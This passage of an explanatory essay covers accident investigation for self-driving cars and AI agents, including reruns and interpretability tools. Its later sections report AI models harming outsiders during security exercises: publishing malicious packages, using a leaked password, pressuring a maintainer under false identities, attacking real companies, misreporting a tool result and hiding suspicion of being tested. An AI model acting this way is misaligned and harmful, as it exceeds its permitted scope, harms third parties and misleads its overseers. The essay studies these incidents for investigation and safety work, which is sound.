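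Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. The classifier had evidently improved, at least for this scene, but without knowing what was wrong with the old one, it is hard to say whether the new one would also recognise someone pushing a pram or a wheelchair.

### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco

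On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) published a redacted reconstruction by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired.

The woman entered a crosswalk against the signal 7.9 seconds before the taxi hit her. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at 21.7 mph without braking, 2.9 seconds before the taxi's impact. She landed in the taxi's lane when the taxi was 21.5 feet away and travelling at 18.4 mph. The software sent a braking command about half a second later, and the taxi hit her at 18.6 mph.

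The taxi ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again 0.05 seconds later to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the movement, so one wheel turned differently from the others. The software registered this as a vehicle fault and stopped the taxi 8.8 seconds after the impact. Otherwise the taxi might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

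Exponent traced the second movement to a mistake about where the taxi had hit her. The collision software calculated the point of impact from her last tracked position. Just before the impact, the lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The recorded position was therefore wrong, and the software registered a side collision instead of a frontal one. It classed side collisions as less severe, so it directed the taxi to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map marked the lane's edge wrongly, and the software did not register the place as a valid stopping point.

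The labels had become unreliable here too, but Exponent concluded that they did not contribute to the dragging. After a collision, the software treated everything except a vehicle as a person, so a correct label would have led to the same response. An investigator who knew only that the labels were unreliable might have blamed the classifier, but the rules connecting the stages show that the error in her position contributed instead.

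It is less clear whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver could not have, and that the taxi might not have either, even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. But Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have been early enough to avoid it. The taxi therefore had more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her to issue that command, which seems ample for a computer.

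Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, criticises what the taxi did even earlier. While the woman was crossing its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and slow down or otherwise protect the pedestrian. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, the software also had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with the two colliding, but it compared those paths only with the taxi's own route and never with each other. Finding this design gap didn't require looking inside the prediction model.

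The published analysis doesn't fully explain why the software lost track of the pedestrian. Blocked lidar is part of the reason, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging. Much of the material on how the software detected objects is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Exponent had no explanation or Cruise withheld one. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and didn't have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Stanford CIS notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

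Cruise's handling of the video shows how much depends on which part of a record people see. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second clip that ended before the dragging, so someone working only from that clip would not have known that the taxi moved again after hitting the pedestrian. Cruise showed journalists a slowed-down version of the clip. The full 45-second video was ready less than five hours after the crash, and by morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff then played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators. According to the law firm that investigated for Cruise, poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of these meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

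In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so they would stay stopped after a collision like this one. Koopman argues that a car that may have hit a person should at least wait for a remote worker's approval before moving. Neither measure requires knowing why the tracking failed.

### Are interface logs enough to prevent accidents?

These two cases strongly support the view that recorded inputs and outputs are enough. In both, the most useful repairs were to the rules between stages and the safeguards around them. Engineers can assume that a classifier will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the car to handle its errors. The NTSB took this view of the Tempe crash. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, so Uber could have planned for the danger without studying its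 network.

The argument is weaker for a safeguard that does more harm the more often the model is wrong. Uber delayed emergency braking because its software raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles may cause other crashes. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At 45 mph the car would need to react to objects much further away, which are harder to identify. Understanding the classifier's mistakes might help engineers reduce the false alarms, which would make stronger safeguards practical.

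Interface logs also help less when a system has fewer interfaces. An end-to-end driving model is a single network, trained largely on recordings of human driving, that takes in camera images and other sensor data and produces the car's steering and speed, or a path to follow. Tesla said that in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, one such network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets.

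Suppose an end-to-end model had been driving in Tempe. The log would contain the images, the car's speed and a series of commands to continue at about 44 mph. An investigator could see that the car failed to slow down, but the log would look the same whether the network had failed to detect the woman, detected her but predicted her path wrongly, or predicted it correctly and still not braked. Engineers also couldn't correct a rule about discarding past positions, because the network would have no such rule. They would have to retrain it or add a safeguard outside it.

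Developers can reduce this problem by training the network to also produce readable outputs, such as a list of objects or a map of occupied space. Tesla has said its network can do this. But these outputs may not influence the driving. A network could list a pedestrian correctly and still produce the command it would have produced for an empty road. Investigators therefore need further tests to establish whether such an output mattered. By contrast, they could be sure the label in Uber's software mattered, because it fed into the prediction through a known rule.

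In December 2025, Waymo described a compromise in which it trains the parts of its system together, but they still pass each other structured information, such as objects and the layout of the road. This should give investigators more evidence, provided the later parts rely on the structured information.

An independent emergency brake like Volvo's would work with an end-to-end model too, and investigators could recommend one without understanding the network. It would help less with errors that don't create an imminent collision, such as passing a stopped school bus.

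### Recent investigations of Waymo and Tesla

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop sign out. The school district in Austin, using footage from cameras on its buses, reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during the same school year. Waymo changed its software in November and recalled about 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported more cases after the software change. NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026.

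The district could tell from its bus cameras, without access to Waymo's software, that the repair had not fully worked. The footage can't show why. The software might have failed to detect the flashing lights, or detected them and responded incorrectly. Waymo's internal logs could show which happened if they record what the software detected. If it missed the lights, explaining why would be difficult for the same reason as explaining the labels in Tempe.

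A collision in Santa Monica raised a question like Koopman's about Cruise. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a primary school. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The car's braking was recorded, but the 14 mph figure is a calculation that depends on Waymo's assumptions about how fast the human would have been driving and how quickly they would have reacted.

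NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time. A fast reaction doesn't answer that question, because a more careful driver might already have been going slower. The log can show which children and parked vehicles the software had detected, but if a learned model chose the speed, the log may not show whether those detections affected it.

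Tesla's system differs because a human driver must supervise it. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving. Some ran red lights and others entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Maryland, and the agency said Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there.

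A regulator can find such a cluster by comparing reports, and can check a repair by watching whether the cars now stop there. But neither method shows which other junctions have the same problem. If the network responded to some feature of that junction's signals, the fault could recur wherever that feature appears. An investigator with only the video and the commands would have to guess the feature and look for other junctions that have it.

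Outsiders often have much less than that. Companies must report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA, which publishes the data. During 2025, Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes in Austin as confidential business information, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not the events that led to it.

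## Rerunning the model under changed conditions

An investigator who has a copy of a car's network can find out which feature of a junction's traffic lights led the car to run them. The investigator feeds the network the recorded video again with one feature altered and checks whether the car would still drive on. Nobody can do this with a human driver, who remembers the crash and can't go back to the moment before it.

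### Replaying a crash with a different driver

Waymo published an early set of such experiments in 2021. Its researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and ran simulations in which the company's software replaced one of the drivers. When the software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had started the crash, it avoided a collision in all 52 simulations. When it replaced the driver who had to react, it avoided the collision in 82% of 39 simulations and made it less severe in another 10%. In the rest, another car hit the software's car from behind, as had happened to the human driver.

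The first result is less impressive than it looks, because replacing a driver with software that doesn't speed or run red lights is enough to remove the cause of many crashes. The second is better evidence of how the software reacts. Both depend on police reports, which seldom contain exact speeds. A follow-up in 2022 added a model of a human driver who is always attentive. In one set of crashes, this model avoided 62.5% and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo's claim about the child in Santa Monica is based on the same kind of comparison.

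These replays change the driver, but to find out why software acted as it did, an investigator has to keep the same software and change the scene. Uber reran the Tempe crash with software that differed from the original in so many ways that the result could not show which change mattered.

Changing the scene is hard with cameras because once the car takes a different path, the recorded images no longer match what it would see. In February 2026 Waymo described a learned simulator that generates camera and lidar data for drives that never took place. This makes more reruns possible, but it also gives the investigator a second opaque model to check, since a small error in how the simulator renders a pedestrian could change the car's response.

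Agents built on language models are easier to rerun because most of their input is text. The investigator can give the agent the exact record up to a chosen moment and has to simulate only what comes afterwards.

### Steps and sample sizes

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a point in the record, usually just before the action under investigation.
2. State a hypothesis that predicts a difference. If an agent attacked a company because it took the company for part of an exercise, clear evidence that the company is real should make attacks rarer.
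3. Edit the record to supply that evidence, leave everything else alone, and keep the unedited version for comparison.
4. Run the model many times from each version, with its usual randomness switched on.
5. Count how often the action occurs in each set of runs and compare the rates.

An edit can also affect the model just by interrupting it, so it helps to test a neutral edit too. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model stopped attacking within ten actions in 5.5% of runs from the unedited record. When researchers inserted neutral text into its reasoning, it did so in 14% of runs. When they inserted a statement that the target was real, it did so in 100%, an increase far too large for the interruption to explain.

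The number of runs needed depends mainly on the size of the difference. Suppose the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄ and difference d, and the investigator makes n runs of each version. Chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard error of about √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n). A common convention accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. This requires d to be about 2.8 standard errors, and so

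$$n \approx \frac{2 \times 2.8^2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{d^2}$$

| Rate before the edit | Rate after the edit | Runs needed of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | about 15 |
| 50% | 40% | about 400 |
| 45% | 40% | about 1,600 |
| 5% | 1% | about 290 |

The formula is rough when n is small or a rate is close to 0% or 100%. It also covers only the chosen point. All the runs from one point share the same history, so a thousand of them measure the model's tendency there precisely but give little information about its tendency an hour earlier. An investigator with a fixed budget often learns more by dividing the runs among several points.

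### Did Mythos 5 take its targets for simulated ones?

Anthropic and AISI both used reruns to study Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, after it harmed or tried to harm outsiders during security exercises. In an exercise for Anthropic, the model published malicious software in a public library of programming packages. One of the machines that installed the software leaked a password, which the model used to enter a company's database. In the AISI tests, the model used false identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Both organisations had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

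In both cases the model repeatedly wrote that its targets were simulated. In July 2026 Anthropic accepted this as the explanation for the first incident. The model's instructions ruled out internet access, so it seemed to have mistaken real systems for part of the exercise, and the company described the incident as closer to an operational failure. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which had rested only on the model's statements.

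One experiment behind the change tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool reply from the incident by itself and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the replies to be probably real. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three replies (about 1%) as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

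The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model raised it only occasionally. Unlike the copies, the original had also read the instruction about internet access, which gave it a reason, though a false one, to expect a simulation.

Changes over time are harder to explain this way because the instruction stayed the same. Researchers paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, it did so in almost none, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

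AISI saw the same drift in its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) questioned the model after every action in 25 reruns, and it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. They then had another model judge the new evidence in each run. It judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and favoured a link in only one.

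If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence that the target was real should have reduced the attacks. Anthropic reran the model from just before the model committed to publishing the package, with and without added signs that the target was real, such as genuine-looking certificates. With the added signs, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of runs in both conditions, and in one run it wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

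The model may still have thought a simulation more likely, since it could admit that a target might be real without believing that it was. AISI's edits left less room for doubt. A long-running agent periodically replaces its record with a summary it writes, because the model can take in only so much text at once. Järviniemi and colleagues edited this summary just before the agent submitted its code. They added up to 16 statements, each saying or giving evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four of these added, Mythos 5 would usually answer, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs, where AISI counted preparing an attack as well as attempting one. By the 3/n rule, its chance of stopping under those conditions was below about 12%.

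### The model's account of its own reasons

When AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, many of the reasons Mythos 5 gave for its answers were bad. In about 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a bot planted by the organisers, though many human programmers keep such files. Other arguments were circular. The model reasoned that the exercise had to have a solution and the other routes were blocked, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise.

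Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning", and found more of it in Mythos 5 than in any other model they compared. The count is not wholly independent evidence, because a model that correctly identifies the maintainer as real will rarely argue the opposite. Still, random mistakes would not all support the same conclusion.

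The answers also varied with the supposed audience. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise that no operator would read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in 7%.

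Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and readings of its internal activity gave only weak hints of unstated doubt. Still, an investigator with only the chain of thought would have reached the July explanation and could not have discovered that it was wrong. It's safer to treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it by rerunning the model with that reason removed.

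The Anthropic monitor that would have missed the first incident flagged about 1% of the actions when given the model's reasoning, and about 50% when given only the instructions, tool calls and results. After its October analysis, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's incident immediately, according to The Indian Express. That may well be true of those systems, but the earlier result is a good reason to test each monitor on a real record, both with and without the written reasoning.

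### What stopped the attacks

Some edits did change the model's behavior. When Anthropic added a line to the tool's reply stating outright that the server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 no longer published the package by its original route in any run. In 22% of runs, however, the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

A reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but it soon wore off:

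| Actions by the model since the reminder | Runs in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

A few dozen runs are enough to establish the drop from 90% to 40%, but the small steps near the bottom could easily be noise. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity led it to continue in the same way, and saw the same pattern in two other incidents. A company that relies on instructions given at the start of a 20-hour task should therefore not expect them to influence the model as strongly at the end.

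AISI put an even blunter instruction into the agent's summary, under a heading telling it not to attack. Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly far below the rate without the instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that operators usually state such limits in their instructions, and a model may give more weight to those than to a note in its own summary.

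Another of Anthropic's incidents shows why an investigator should try several hypotheses. During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target, and it wrote openly that the company was real. Adding a registration record that showed an established business only reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system refusing access reduced it to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read information without altering anything. A firm message from the operator reduced it to zero. The model had apparently assumed that it had permission, so more evidence that the company was real could not have helped.

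In another incident, an unreleased research model's target machine shut down automatically, and the model broke into a stranger's system while looking for it. Anthropic reran the model with an added instruction that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. In every run, the model gave up within four turns of the target disappearing. Offering an agent a way to stop looks like an easy precaution.

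### How likely was the outcome?

The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and ended its attack. It stopped in only 5.5% of reruns of this case, so the original outcome may have been due to luck rather than good judgment. When researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one, the model never stopped.

How much luck was involved depends on something the reruns did not measure. If every stretch of ten actions offered a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping at some point in the next 300 actions would be

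$$1-(1-0.055)^{30} \approx 82\%$$

If the same feature of the record kept the model going each time, though, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but longer reruns would help it find out.

By contrast, Mythos 5 began the attack on the maintainer in 83% of reruns from one point in AISI's record, according to Anthropic's separate analysis, published on 23 October 2026. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models did so in between 0% and 13% of reruns. From that point on, the attack was the expected result for Mythos 5 but unusual for the other models. The 83% does not measure how likely Mythos 5 was to reach that point, and drawing conclusions about causes from it requires further assumptions.

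### Why do newer models do better?

Both organisations also built new simulated exercises and ran several models through them to see whether the behaviour was more general. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into someone's system. AISI built 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

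| Model | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Tried to deliver malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

AISI's measure is much narrower, which probably explains a good part of the difference between the columns. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 AISI runs and might have gone further with more space. Among models that only AISI tested in this way, the rates were 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

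The later models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both measures. Anthropic thinks changes in training are responsible, and cites a comparison of two training runs as evidence. It also found that the newer models were less likely to decide that their surroundings were simulated, and less likely to do serious harm even when they decided this.

AISI says it can't confidently attribute the fall to better training. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested on its conduct, rather than its hacking skill, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. The newer models may have behaved well because they suspected a test, in which case their low rates would not carry over to ordinary use.

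Both explanations could be partly right, and the evidence so far doesn't separate them. Anthropic also used simulations to score its two training runs, so the better-scoring version might also have been quicker to suspect a test. Reruns from the records of real incidents are somewhat more informative, because every tool reply in those records came from a real system. Opus 5 declined to take the next step in all runs that started where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85%. But Opus 5 almost never declined when started from a similar point in the research model's record. The improvement therefore seems real, but only in some situations.

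More convincing simulations would be a better test. UK AISI has built a tool that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company and substantially reduces how often models mention that they might be in a test. If the newer models kept their low rates in simulations they rarely questioned, AISI's explanation would be much weaker.

A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. The newer Anthropic models mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a more skilled model with the same tendencies wouldn't attack. AISI suggests that differences in ability may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

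### What can go wrong with a rerun

Once the model takes an action that differs from the original run, the record no longer shows what would happen next, so someone has to invent the replies. Both organisations used a language model for this. In 89% of AISI's new exercises, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of the main analysis of the incident because the model also suspected a simulation too often in those reruns.

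Such a suspicion can distort the results in either direction. A model that believes it is in a harmless simulation may attack more freely than it would in reality, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may attack less.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models have also said this when the setting was real. They cite OpenAI's report that this happened in 0.76% of its internal use. The rule is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but less useful for explaining an accident, because the investigator needs to know what the model would have done if it had received real replies.

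Reruns that start partway through a record are also influenced by the behaviour already in it. If the record contains fifty steps towards an attack, a model may take a fifty-first, whatever the reason for the earlier ones. When one model continues another's record, it starts from choices that it might never have made. Järviniemi and colleagues also changed the agent's summary before any of their runs, replacing misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. This made their questions about evidence fairer, but it meant that the reruns didn't start from the text the agent had in July. Starting from the beginning would avoid both problems, but each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work by the model, and most full reruns might never reach the situation under investigation.

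Automated graders are another source of error, since people can't read thousands of continuations. Suppose a grader misses 10% of attacks and wrongly reports an attack in 5% of other runs. A true rate of 60% would appear as

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 56\%$$

and a true rate of 1% as about 6%. Low rates suffer most. A comparison between two conditions holds up better, because the same errors affect both and shrink the difference without creating one. That protection fails if the edit itself affects the grader, for example by making the model write more about real victims.

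Results also depend on what the grader counts. In two Anthropic experiments that started from the same point in the Mythos 5 record, the model went ahead in about 45% of runs in one and about 77% in the other, apparently because the experiments counted different actions over different numbers of turns. The wording of questions also affects results. Six of the seven models that AISI compared often attacked in conditions where they answered that this would harm real people. When AISI asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

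The two organisations' results are not fully independent either. They shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and UK AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5 to simulate the surroundings and grade the results, even though Opus 5 was also one of the models it tested. METR is reviewing the incidents separately. All the experiments concern security exercises with the usual safeguards off, and AISI has said there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

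Even a well-run experiment may not show why an edit had no effect. Mythos 5 may have detected the added signs of a real system and acted the same way anyway, or it may have written about them in its reasoning while its choice of action depended on something else. Either would produce the same 45%, so to tell them apart an investigator has to look at what happens inside the network between the evidence and the action.

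## Examining the model's internal representations

When a model is given evidence that a target is real and its actions don't change, the network may have failed to represent the evidence, or it may have represented it but given it little weight in choosing the action. Researchers use interpretability tools to try to distinguish these cases by reading or altering activations, the numbers that a network's units produce as it runs. A language model produces a long list of activations for every token at each of its layers, the successive stages of the calculation.

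### Reading one fact with a probe

A probe tests whether the activations carry a particular piece of information. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an end-to-end driving network registered a pedestrian before a crash. The investigator runs the network on several thousand images that people have already labelled and saves the activations h from one layer. A standard fitting procedure then finds weights w and a constant b that make the score

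$$w \cdot h + b$$

positive for images with a pedestrian and negative for the rest. If the score also works on images kept out of the fitting, the investigator applies it to the activations from the crash.

Fitting a probe takes little effort compared with labelling the images. But a probe can test only for a property that somebody thought to label, and it may detect something correlated with that property instead. If most of the labelled pedestrians were at crosswalks, the probe may detect crosswalks, and would miss someone like the woman in Tempe even if the network had represented her.

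A flexible probe can also learn things that the network never did. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave words arbitrary labels and found that some popular probes learned these almost as well as real grammatical categories. Comparing a probe's score on real categories with its score on arbitrary labels guards against mistaking what the probe learned for what the network learned.

Even a sound probe shows only that information is present in the model. For example, a driving network may encode the colour of parked cars without using it to steer.

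### Swapping a value between two runs

An investigator can change an internal value to find out whether it affected the output. Activation patching does this by copying a value from one run into another.

Suppose a car drove through a red light with the sun low behind the signal. When the investigator reruns the network on the same video with the glare removed, the car stops. Two internal units, A and B, differ between the runs. In this invented network, the braking signal is

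$$y = 0.7A + 0.3B$$

and the car stops if y is above 5.

| Run | A | B | Braking signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with glare | 1 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Comparison, without glare | 9 | 6 | 8.1 |
| Original, with A from the comparison | 9 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Original, with B from the comparison | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |

Swapping in A restores (7.5 − 1.9)/(8.1 − 1.9), or about 90%, of the difference between the runs, and the car stops. Swapping in B restores about 10%, and the car drives on. The glare therefore affected the braking mainly through A. A probe could not have shown this, because both units carry information about the glare.

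Patching can mislead when one unit can back up another. Suppose the braking signal is instead the larger of A and B, and both are 1 in the original run and 9 in the comparison run. Copying either 9 into the original run raises the signal to 9, so each unit looks decisive. Copying a 1 into the comparison run changes nothing, because the other unit is still at 9, so neither unit seems to matter. Neither unit is necessary, because either can produce the signal alone. An investigator who swaps in only one direction, or only one unit at a time, would miss this.

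A swap can also create a combination that never occurs in real driving, such as A at 9 and B at 4, and investigators may not learn much from the network's response about how it normally works.

The method requires a copy of the model whose activations the investigator can alter, and a comparison run that differs in only one relevant respect. It also takes a lot of computing. A network with 100 layers and a record of 10,000 tokens has a million places to swap activations, even if the investigator copies all of a layer's activations for one token at once. Researchers often use gradients, the slopes used in training, to estimate which swaps are worth running.

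### Sparse features and attribution graphs

Knowing that A matters doesn't explain what A represents. A single unit in a large network often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many units instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few patterns, called features, out of a large stock. It approximates the activation h as a sum of patterns dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and its training minimises

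$$\Big\|h - \sum_i a_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. A person or another model then names each feature from the inputs that activate it most strongly.

An attribution graph links such features into a chain and estimates how much each contributed to later features and to one particular output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case that resembles a small accident inquiry. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict.

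A log would show both numbers, but not whether the model had processed the tool's reply. The attribution graph showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the question, before it called the tool. The tool's result and the earlier answer both contributed to the final answer, but the earlier answer contributed more. The model had therefore processed the reply but given it too little weight. The reruns of Mythos 5 could not make this kind of distinction.

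Most attempts don't produce such clear results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only part of the calculation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. An agent that works for 10 hours or more produces far too much text to analyse in full this way, so an investigator has to choose in advance which few moments to examine.

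A list of features can also be incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor look for what was wrong with a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers. Sparse features helped the auditor see individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none of the features represented the idea that connected those habits. An investigator who relied on the list could have concluded that the model did not represent that idea.

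### Turning activations into text

The outputs of these tools still need an expert to interpret them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, produces ordinary paragraphs instead. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a short text z about it. A reconstructor, AR, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average error

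$$\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested explained 60–80% of the variation between activations. An NLA that always guessed the average activation would explain none of it.

The formula doesn't reward a text for being true, or even readable, so the two parts could have developed a private code that only looked like English. The researchers reduced this risk by first training both parts on ordinary summaries. They then checked for a code by shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the texts. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

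The main advantage of an NLA is that an investigator can use it without having a hypothesis first. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and had it write the second. At the end of the first line, before the model had written anything, the NLA text already mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme that the model went on to use. To test this, the researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations, a technique called steering. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although steering worked only about half the time.

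Another test is more convincing because the edit did not name the expected answer. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. Steering with a random pattern had a smaller effect.

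NLAs also invent details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's output included a particular source that the passage did not mention. Claims were more often true when they described general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. Researchers could establish this by comparing claims about the input with the input itself. They have no such check for claims about what the model suspected or intended, so the error rate is unknown for the claims that matter most to an inquiry.

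The result also depends on which layer the investigator examines. In the model trained to exploit scoring biases, an NLA just before the middle layer produced texts that described those biases as a known phenomenon. Texts from an NLA two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of the individual biases but not the general phenomenon.

An activation oracle is a similar tool that answers questions about an activation, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10% either way. When asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

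Running NLAs on a long record takes a lot of compute. Each explanation can be almost 500 tokens long and covers only one activation, so explaining every token of a million-token session at a single layer could require generating up to 500 million tokens. Investigators therefore usually explain only a sample of the activations.

### Suspicions that the model doesn't write down

AISI could not tell whether Anthropic's newer models attacked less often because of better training or because they suspected they were being tested. Reading a model's written reasoning only partly answers this, because the model may not mention its suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools indicated that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in writing.

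Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs can detect when Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They used an NLA to produce a text for each of 50 random tokens per transcript, and counted the transcript if any of those texts referred to an evaluation. They counted 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they counted more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations where they tried it.

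These comparisons support using NLAs to find out which of two reruns aroused more suspicion, but not treating 29% as the true share of transcripts in which a model suspected a test. In a blackmail evaluation, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote about being tested. The written remarks took up a small part of a long answer, and the 50 sampled tokens mostly missed them.

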